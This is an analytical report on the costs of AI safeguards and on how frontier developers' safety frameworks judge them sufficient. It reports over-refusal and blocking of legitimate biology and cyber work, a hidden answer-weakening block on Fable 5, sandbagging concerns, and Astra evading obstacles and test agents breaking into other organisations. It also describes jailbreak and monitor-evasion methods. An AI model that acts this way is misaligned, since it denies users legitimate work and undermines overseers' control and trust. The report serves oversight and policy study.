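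Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit the company that asks for them. His proposed law would apply only to frontier developers, so it wouldn't burden small competitors directly. The thresholds and the waiting period would also affect the most advanced developer first, giving those behind it time to catch up. Anthropic might still benefit if it already had the safeguards the law required and its rivals had to build them.

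International competition is a more serious difficulty. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States is in much the same position as a single company that pauses alone. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead. Export controls might extend the lead, but they may also make China less willing to coordinate. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

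Other critics think the proposals are too weak. According to the blogger thezvi, Amodei must believe that competent management and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, since Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier would otherwise make no sense. Thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On this view, a slowdown that ends once every developer has reached those standards would have little value.

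Within hours of Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits would restrict how capable AI becomes as well as how quickly it develops. They would be hard to enforce, since a regulator would have to measure abilities that no person has.

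## What does each measure cost, and how is cost set against risk?

A pause is disruptive because it stops harmless work along with dangerous work. Refusals and monitoring let most work continue, but they add a small burden to every request, and part of that burden falls on people who pose no danger. Developers have published figures for computing power and wrongly blocked requests, but almost nothing about lost revenue.

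### The computing bill for monitoring

The largest published figure is for OpenAI's monitoring of its own research. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored, though it varies substantially between workloads. Inference is the computing a model does to produce output, rather than to update its weights. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all other use of Astra with tools.

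The monitor would add less than 20% to the total computing for a training run. If a run spent half its computing on generating attempts at tasks and half on learning from them (an invented split), the monitor would add 10% to the total. The estimate also doesn't show the cost of monitoring customers, because Astra was unreleased at the time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI is paying for the monitoring itself rather than charging for it, although it doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

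Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are far cheaper, though they weren't at first. The first prototype refused too much and used a lot of computing power, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An improved version still added 23.7% to computing costs and refused 0.38% more harmless queries. For the current system, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these figures are about 1% and 0.05%.

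*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computation its classifiers need. The older design checked questions and answers separately, so a user could hide a recipe by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings". A single classifier that read both together was harder to evade but needed 50% more computation. The researchers then put a small classifier in front of the large one, and later replaced the small one with a probe, which reuses computation the model has already done. On one open model, the probe would need about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then uses both to decide.

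| System | Computing, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and credible, but the other two columns need more careful interpretation. Testers found only one serious jailbreak in the final system and two in the single classifier, so the difference could be due to chance. The 13 they found in the older design are better evidence that it was weaker.

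The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also makes the new design look better than it is. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the fall must have come from something other than the design, perhaps different thresholds or different traffic.

The gap between Anthropic's 1% overhead and OpenAI's 20% mostly reflects the different tasks their systems perform. Anthropic's system looks for one family of dangerous content and rarely needs its most compute-intensive stage. OpenAI's uses powerful models to investigate whether a long series of actions, which may each be routine, adds up to a break-in. Anthropic cut its classifiers' overhead about fortyfold by redesigning them, so OpenAI's may fall too, but a probe can't fully replace the models that investigate.

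### What a stricter detector costs

A detector scores each response and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, used responses from an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, to measure how many more false positives a lower threshold produces. They set thresholds that should have flagged 1% or 5% of harmless responses, then tested them on new responses.

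| Detector | Intended false positives | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1% | 89.6% | 3.9% |
| Probe | 5% | 98.6% | 19.0% |
| Separate model reading the text | 1% | 92.8% | 0.2% |
| Separate model reading the text | 5% | 98.3% | 6.2% |

Suppose a service produces a million responses, of which 100 are harmful. At the looser setting, the probe catches about 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 39,000 others. At the stricter setting, it catches about 99 and wrongly flags 190,000. The stricter setting therefore catches about nine more harmful responses but adds about 151,000 false positives, or about 17,000 for each additional harmful response caught.

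Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a wrongly blocked response costs a user $1 in lost time, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if a harmful response does more than about $17,000 of damage on average. Spam almost certainly does less damage than that, but help with a biological weapon might do more, even if only one such response in a million led to an attack, because the attack could do many billions of dollars of damage.

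The developer can also use a more accurate detector. At its looser setting, the separate text model caught slightly more than the probe did and wrongly flagged about 2,000 responses instead of 39,000. It needs much more computing, though, so the developer spends more to disrupt fewer users. Another option is to make each wrong flag less disruptive, as Anthropic does by sending flagged traffic to a second classifier instead of refusing it immediately.

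At both settings, Guan and colleagues' probe flagged nearly four times as many harmless responses as they intended. A developer can have the same problem when real traffic differs from the examples it used to set the threshold, and it may not discover the true false-positive rate until customers complain.

### Fable 5: breadth instead of delay

In June 2026 Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked far too much, rather than hold the model back until it had better ones. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting would have delayed general access by "weeks or months".

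Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless to make it less likely that a harmful one gets through, and calls these extra blocked requests a "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as writing exploits, low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and ordinary defence. It meant to block the first two. It also blocked a large fraction of the third, and some of the fourth by accident.

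To build even these blunt classifiers, Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before launch, doubling the number of people working on the problem. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined the company, called the result "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The company's figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all users, who were affected very unevenly. Someone drafting contracts might never see the fallback to Opus 4.8, while a virologist would see it almost every time. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. That drop probably overstates what users lost. Even the much older Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% on these questions in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, so the lower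 score presumably counts blocked questions as wrong instead of using the fallback's answers.

The score on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer practical tasks, includes tasks on which Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on those Opus 4.8 took over. The overall score was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of the tasks involved a fallback. If those tasks were no harder than the rest, the safeguards lowered the score by less than a percentage point.

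Anthropic then narrowed the classifiers in stages. It briefly reversed this at the end of June, after the US government objected to a jailbreak, by adding a classifier that flagged harmless coding more often. On 7 August it released a biology update that cut fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, mostly by allowing questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their research.

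Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity by September. Part of this drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the model find software flaws, though not write exploits for them. That policy change adds some risk, whereas improving the detector would not.

I think Anthropic's choice was easier to defend than the complaints suggest.

A delay would also have left biologists, along with everyone else, with Opus 4.8. The broad launch left biologists roughly where they were and gave other users a better model, but it added risk because users can't jailbreak a model until it is released.

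### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that Anthropic disclosed only in the model's 319-page system card. When a request seemed to be about developing frontier AI models, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

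Anthropic chose a hidden block because it could ship one quickly, according to its statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). People can probe a visible block by changing their wording until something gets through, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden block can be narrower, with very few false positives.

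But the 0.03% figure was a poor measure of the cost. A user who sees a block can rephrase the request or try another model, while one who gets a quietly weakened answer may build on it. Anyone working on AI also has to wonder whether a bad answer was sabotage or an ordinary mistake. Critics also objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

Within two days Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as in biology and cybersecurity. It warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Anthropic had avoided both delay and false positives by giving up honesty with its users, and it accepted the risk of more false positives when they objected.

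### Thirty days of data

Some attacks show up only across many requests, so Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its strongest models for at least 30 days. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations, so the rule affected only organisations with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the company stores nothing after answering. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time a person looked at it.

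Businesses with sensitive information objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic then relaxed it in September, but the headline overstates the change. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention was still the default in late November. Eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but this option was temporary and Anthropic could withdraw it.

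The planned replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, would keep the monitoring but move the records to cloud storage that the customer controls, where Anthropic's automated systems would check them. Anthropic worked out the plan with more than 100 customers. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, which probably made it harder for Anthropic to insist on its own.

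Until the new system arrives, real-time classifiers still check requests from customers with zero retention, but Anthropic can't review those requests later. It has accepted this gap in its monitoring to keep these customers. The gap may be small if they are established companies with few malicious staff, but it would matter more if someone stole one of their accounts.

### Does safety training make a model less able?

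Refusal training adds no separate check to each request, so its running cost is close to nothing. But it could make the model worse at other things. Guan and colleagues tested this on three open models, using a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. One jailbreak's success rate fell from 41.1% to 2.7%. Scores for general knowledge and maths changed by less than a percentage point, and the programming score fell from 74.7% to 71.3%.

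The clearer drawback was over-refusal, which rose from 20.5% to 27.7% on a test of harmless requests. The benefit was also fragile. After the researchers trained the models further on ordinary, harmless examples, over-refusal fell to 17.5%, but the jailbreak worked 43.6% of the time.

Developers can also add safety material earlier, while the model is first learning from text. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger and added examples of refusals. A model given this material from the start averaged 37.2% on seven ability tests. Models given it later, or trained only on safe text, averaged between 35.6% and 36.7%.

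The safety material did no obvious damage, but the experiment could hardly have detected subtle damage. The models were tiny, with 1.7 billion parameters, and did about as well as guessing on one multiple-choice test. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on ordinary, unfiltered text for comparison. Neither study can show whether safety training makes a frontier model worse at tasks such as long research projects.

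Differences between existing models suggest that safety and usefulness can improve together. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on long tool-use tasks, some legitimate and some not. GPT-5.6 Sol had an unsafe-completion rate of 2% and an over-refusal rate of 7%, compared with 58% and 33% for Mistral Large 3. A model that understands a situation better can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. But there is still a trade-off among the better models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower unsafe-completion rate than Llama 3.3 (4% against 7%) but a higher over-refusal rate (17% against 10%).

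### Who pays

| Cost | Refusal training | Monitoring | Access restriction | Pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | No published figure | About 1% for Anthropic's weapons classifiers; about 20% for OpenAI's research monitoring | No published figure | No published figure for idle machines |
| Lost usefulness | Under 1 point on knowledge and maths, 3 on programming (small models) | A weaker model in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch | Public Opus 5.5 completed none of 50 hacking attempts; Red Team users' version completed 34 | Everything the paused work would have produced |
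| False positives | Over-refusal up 7 points (small models) | At most 0.05% of queries for the weapons classifiers; no overall figure for Fable 5 | Number of legitimate applicants rejected: unpublished | All harmless work within the pause |
| Privacy | None | 30 days of stored conversations by default | Identity, business and sometimes background checks | None |
| Delay | No published figure | Weeks or months, had Anthropic waited for precise biology classifiers | Two days for a Defense Access decision, as a target | 11 days to at least six weeks |
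| Lost revenue | No published figure | No published figure | No published figure | No published figure |
| Who bears it | Users with harmless but suspicious-sounding requests | The developer for computing; users for blocks and privacy | Applicants and those left out | The developer, its investors and waiting customers |

The empty revenue row matters because a developer's managers probably worry most about revenue. Some prices are public, but they don't measure lost sales. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's base price, but that doesn't show how many customers left over blocked requests or stored data. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems but gave no figure.

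The row on who pays helps explain why developers may prefer some measures to others. A company sees its computing bill every month, but it learns that it has wrongly blocked a biologist only if he complains or cancels. It may therefore use broad blocks more freely than it would if it had to compensate him.

### Setting the costs against a catastrophe

All these costs can be measured in principle, and most are immediate. The main benefit, preventing a catastrophe, is harder to observe. When a classifier blocks a question about a virus, Anthropic doesn't learn whether the person was a student or a terrorist, or whether a terrorist would have failed even with an answer.

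Whether a safeguard is worth its cost depends heavily on the estimate of how much it reduces risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in 10,000. Its expected benefit is $100 million a year, so it is worth having. If it lowers the chance by only one in 100,000, the benefit is $10 million and it isn't. Nobody could tell which estimate was right by waiting to see how often disasters happen.

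Even with the more favourable estimate, the developer might not want to pay, because other people would bear most of the trillion-dollar loss. If the disaster would cost the company itself $20 billion, its own expected benefit is $2 million, far less than the $50 million it has to spend. Liability law, regulation or the conscience of its staff could close some of that gap, but a company that weighed only its own money would spend too little on safety.

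The benefits are easier to estimate for unauthorised model action than for biological weapons. Models attempt forbidden actions often enough for developers to count the attempts and see how many a monitor stops. There is still no such record for an AI-assisted pandemic. Anthropic justified its broad biology block by how bad the worst case could be, without publishing a probability.

Safeguards also burden outsiders. Anthropic estimates that Mythos 5 made parts of drug-design work about ten times faster for the company's own experts. If safeguards block researchers elsewhere who could have gained even a fraction of that speedup, some treatments will arrive later, and no developer's accounts will include the harm to patients who wait for them.

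## How do developers decide which combination is enough?

A developer can't count the catastrophes its safeguards prevent, but it still has to decide whether those safeguards are enough to train or release a model. Safety frameworks guide this decision with two kinds of rule. An outcome rule sets how safe the result must be and allows any mixture of safeguards that achieves it, so better monitoring can make up for weaker refusals. A list of required measures allows less substitution, because the developer needs every item on it, however good the others are.

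In the invented example of 10,000 harmful attempts, an outcome rule might allow at most 100 successes. The developer could meet it with two independent 90% layers for $2 million instead of one 99% layer for $5 million. A rule that lists required measures might instead require two 90% layers, and a developer whose layers share a weakness would then comply even though 500 attempts got through. But an inspector can check a list fairly easily, whereas checking the outcome requires knowing how often the layers fail together, which the developer itself may not know.

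### What the frameworks require

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses both kinds of rule. It covers abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold when it could create a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

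Before it releases a model with High biological or cyber abilities, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of misuse. It can do so by showing that every plausible known route to severe harm is "sufficiently addressed by one or more" of three claims:

- Users can't get the harmful help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Monitors will catch misusers before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
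- The people who have access won't use the model to cause severe harm.

These claims correspond to refusal training, monitoring and access restriction, and "one or more" means that any of them can suffice alone if it is good enough.

OpenAI doesn't have the same choice about security, because every High model requires a fixed list of practices, including tightly limited staff access, round-the-clock incident response and independent audits. This makes sense, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring. For Critical models, version 2 doesn't list security practices or describe adequate safeguards. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified them.

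For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, a bug bounty and security controls. Anthropic may change the details, but any replacements must be at least as robust. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

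Anthropic promises much less about misaligned models. Once a model could plausibly sabotage safety work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, the company commits to describing the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk. It expects to do more but doesn't guarantee it.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are outcome rules. At each threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. For known weapons, the argument would probably need restrictions on the model's behaviour "and/or" ways to detect and act on misuse quickly, so a developer could rely mainly on either. But Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't. Its firmest promises are therefore mostly about measures it already has, and it uses outcome rules for problems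 it may not be able to solve by itself. It explains that lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid".

Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattacks. GovAI notes that earlier versions of the policy listed cyber operations only as an ability under assessment, and that version 3.0 removed that listing. So the cyber classifiers and the vetting of cyber customers, the most visible safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, don't follow from any threshold in the policy that is supposed to govern Anthropic's most serious risks.

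METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm in that way. Meta also defines its thresholds by what a model could help someone do. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relies more than most on scores on quantitative tests.

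| Developer and threshold | Operative words | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: misuse | "one or more of the following claims" | Outcome, any mixture |
| OpenAI, High: security | "We will require the following practices" | List |
| OpenAI, Critical | "halt further development" until standards exist | Stop, then a standard still to be written |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | List with replaceable items |
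| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections" | Minimum strength, based on the same list |
| Anthropic, misaligned models | "detail the state of our AI systems' capabilities and propensities" | Disclosure |
| Anthropic, automated research | "eyes on everything", with security research, alignment checks and outside review | List of projects |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Heightened risk "absent mitigation measures" | Threshold defined by harm |
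| Meta, critical risk | If the risk "cannot be mitigated, we will stop development" | Outcome, with a stop if it fails |
| xAI | Thresholds and procedures it "may utilize" | Permission rather than a requirement |

Meta's framework calls for stopping development only if no safeguards reduce the risk enough, so any combination that does so would let development continue. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, including Meta's, Google DeepMind's and the version of Anthropic's policy that still had its pause commitment. xAI's framework had conditions only for halting deployment.

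### From test results to a judgement

To decide whether its safeguards are enough, OpenAI, for example, first measures what the model can do, using a version that almost never refuses and the best tools available. It treats the result as a lower bound because users may find better methods later. If the model might be deliberately underperforming, the company either finds a way around this or assumes a cautious upper limit on its abilities.

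OpenAI next works out how someone could use those abilities to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it on its own. It then matches safeguards to each route and decides how to test each safeguard and what result would be good enough. For refusals, it might measure how much time and money a tester needs to find a jailbreak. For account bans, it might count how many new accounts a tester can open without detection. To test a system that monitors the model's own conduct, testers can train an agent to be as hostile as possible and measure how often the monitor catches it.

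The company collects all this in a "Safeguards Report", along with an assessment of the residual risk and any important limits of the evidence. Assessing the residual risk takes the most judgement, because good results for each safeguard don't establish how safe the combination is. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, more attacks got past a stack of safeguards than the separate tests had predicted. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, but abandoned this as flawed. An ordinary capability test doesn't include someone trying hard to evade the safeguards, so a low score could make the model look safer than it is. Testing each safeguard more thoroughly fixes that problem, but makes it easier to miss weaknesses that the safeguards share.

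The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the safeguard sections generally don't set a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is largely right, because OpenAI lists possible tests in fairly close detail but doesn't give the score a safeguard has to reach, which the company chooses for each release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced version 2, promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising a risk, but outsiders can't tell how strong they are without a pass mark.

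A pass mark in the framework wouldn't be enough by itself, because the score depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol looked safe on one set of biology prompts and did very badly on another, so a developer with a fixed 95% target could pass by choosing easier prompts. It would be more useful for developers to publish the test method and the required score before testing the new model, perhaps keeping the prompts secret so nobody could train on them.

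Some developers write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the risk that Anthropic's own models would take harmful actions. They concluded that the risk of such actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". An internal team and METR both reviewed the argument, and Anthropic published the reviews. The report was a practice run, because Anthropic (2025) had decided that Claude Opus 4 didn't cross the threshold that would have required one. Anthropic said the report wasn't "load-bearing", so a negative review could have embarrassed the company but wouldn't have stopped a release.

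### Who decides, and who checks?

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether to go ahead. It can ask for more tests, better safeguards or a different kind of release, such as one to fewer people. Its instructions are to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk, which probably favours limiting access over stopping work. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. He can also decide without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse him, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but company leaders appoint the advisory group's members and chair.

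OpenAI's framework gives outsiders a smaller role and no veto. The company says it will use independent evaluators if it thinks a release needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available, and it may ask outside experts for opinions.

Anthropic leaves the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. The main check on their decision is the Risk Report, which the company must publish every three to six months. For each major threat, the company has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and judge whether the benefits justify the risk. It also has to report where its practice departed from what the previous report described. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version.

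Anthropic published the first of these reports in February 2026 and the second, which was 186 pages long, in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. Anthropic promises to maintain a list of protections that includes classifiers, so it could have believed for almost a year that it was fully complying when it wasn't. Its best tests of whether a model could automate research were also no longer informative because the models scored too well.

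These disclosures are evidence that the reports are more than publicity. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says he had expected little from the reports but came to think that Anthropic was revealing alarming information it could have kept to itself. He notes that this assumes Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst. GovAI also worries that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

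A full outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The trust is separate from the shareholders and helps choose the company's directors. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements with it. A separate yearly check covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so a bad decision could pass if it was carefully documented.

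Laws in California and the European Union add some outside pressure, but the companies have written documents separate from their voluntary frameworks to comply with them. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May for this purpose, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. A company may therefore face no legal consequences for breaking a promise made only in a voluntary framework.

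Experts already favoured outside checks in 2024. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists in AI safety, infrastructure, weapons and other fields how effective and feasible they considered 27 measures, and which combinations they preferred. The three measures with the most support were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed with each of them in all four risk areas surveyed. These measures are mostly ways of finding out whether safeguards work, rather than safeguards that stop an attack directly.

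The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about whether the opinions in the survey were right. They support incident reporting, since Anthropic found its own three intrusions when it reviewed its past tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They also support outside review, because METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that could have let agents hide many of their actions. But the timing of the audits now looks too narrow, because the models broke into other organisations during testing and a check just before release would have been too late.

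### Why OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient

OpenAI's decision on Astra was its first for a model that it considered Critical. It based that rating on tests of Astra's ability to attack software. Astra scored perfectly on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

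The company then had to address two ways Astra could lead to severe harm: people could misuse it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself. The company's announcement gave the following evidence.

| Route to harm | Evidence for the safeguards | Missing from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| People misusing Astra | Better refusals in jailbreak tests, classifiers, stricter limits for risky accounts, attacks by testers | The required score, and results of the latest attacks, which were still under way |
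| Astra acting without permission | Tests with bait and with rejected commands, monitoring of reasoning and actions, hardened training systems | How often the monitor misses harmful actions, and details of the retrospective Hugging Face tests |

In the test with rejected commands, an automated reviewer refused a command Astra had tried to run. Astra could then stop or look for a safer method, but it failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a badly configured reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. This is a good result, but it covers only one kind of obstacle. In the system card's broader test, Astra tried to get around obstacles in about a fifth of runs.

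From this evidence, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Outsiders couldn't verify that conclusion from the announcement, which gave no estimate of the remaining risk and no limit on how much risk was acceptable. The system card published with the model added many test results, and several outside groups tested parts of Astra's behaviour. But the remaining risk also depends on how many people will attack the model and how much damage a successful attack would do. Even with perfect test data, someone would have to decide how much risk the public should bear, and OpenAI's chief executive or his delegate made that decision.

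The order of events is also a problem, because OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. It was still rewriting the framework later that month, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 28 August, it restarted its large training run after putting new requirements in place, and four days later it declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient.

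OpenAI says it had the necessary safeguards and so didn't have to halt. But it wrote the standard when it already had a valuable model that would have to meet it, and a company in that position is tempted to require only what it can deliver. OpenAI could fairly reply that it also knew much more by then. A standard written in 2025 might have barely covered agents that escape from a test and attack another company, and the summer's incidents led OpenAI to tighten its protections against exactly that. OpenAI could have used this knowledge and still guarded against the temptation by asking an outside body to approve the new standard before it restarted training.

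### "Reinforcing" safeguards and what the rules allow

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI described monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce one another, and said that its monitors "cannot replace good alignment".

The rules in version 2 would let them do so for a High model. To show that it has sufficiently reduced the risk from a misaligned model, OpenAI can rely on "one or more" of five claims: the model can't act alone, has good values, follows instructions reliably, works under effective oversight, or lacks the access it would need to do harm. The company could therefore release a badly aligned model without breaking the rules if oversight were good enough.

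This flexibility can be reasonable. A small model that can't carry out a long task alone doesn't need an elaborate monitor to stop it taking over a network, and a rule requiring all five protections would waste money. But OpenAI again judges what is "good enough", and for a model such as Astra, no single protection seems close to that standard.

In practice, OpenAI has been stricter than this rule requires. It used alignment, monitoring and security together for Astra, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's unauthorised behaviour even though it had a monitor available. Its conduct so far matches its statements more closely than its framework does. But outsiders can't rely on conduct as they can on a rule, because a company can become less careful without having to announce it.

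Anthropic has written one substitution into its rules more openly. In October 2024 it changed its policy to require both access controls and monitoring for models released to sufficiently trusted users, instead of resistance to intensive attacks by testers, which it still required for models released to the general public. It later released Mythos 5 to cyber defenders in roughly this way. The rule lets vetting replace robust refusals but still requires monitoring, which is reasonable because someone can steal a vetted user's account.

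thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers flexibility the basic design principle of Anthropic's current policy. An outcome rule needs some flexibility to be useful, since the best mixture of safeguards changes from model to model. It becomes a weakness when the company can choose the measures, the test and the pass mark all at once.

### When rivals have weaker safeguards

A developer may also decide that weaker safeguards are enough because of what its rivals have released. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a refusal may only send him there, while the safeguard still hinders honest users. On this argument, a developer should judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models and tools, and relax safeguards that no longer reduce that risk.

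Under OpenAI's framework, if the company can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared, focusing on a shorter statement from the company that left out the conditions.

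The main objection to judging safeguards by marginal risk is that each developer can cite the others. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, each with safeguards that would stop 99% of 10,000 harmful attempts, and attackers use whichever model is easier to misuse. If both models are protected, 100 attempts succeed. If one company drops its safeguards, all 10,000 succeed, even if the other keeps its own. The second company can then truthfully say that dropping its safeguards would add no risk. If it does, the first can say that restoring its safeguards would not reduce risk, since attackers would use the other model. Each company's marginal risk is zero, even though together they have caused 9,900 more attempts to succeed.

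This is the weakest-link problem from earlier, with two companies instead of two routes to one model. Their safeguards are complements, because one company's are much more useful if the other's are good. Marginal-risk reasoning is correct for each company alone, but it leads to the wrong conclusion about what they should do together.

Marginal risk also falls to zero less often than the example suggests. Some attackers won't know about the unprotected model, or won't find it as good. If a fifth of the attempts stayed with the careful company, its safeguards would still stop 1,980 of them. A developer is also still responsible for containing its own agents, even if a rival is careless.

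OpenAI's third condition answers part of the objection, because a developer that has to remain more protective than a careless rival can't sink below that rival's level. But it could fall to just above that level, as could every other company with the same clause, leaving the whole industry only slightly safer than its worst member. The first condition doesn't necessarily prevent this, because in the two-company example lowering the safeguards adds no overall risk. The public announcement may be the best protection, because it would embarrass the company lowering its safeguards, and governments would learn from it which rival had started the decline.

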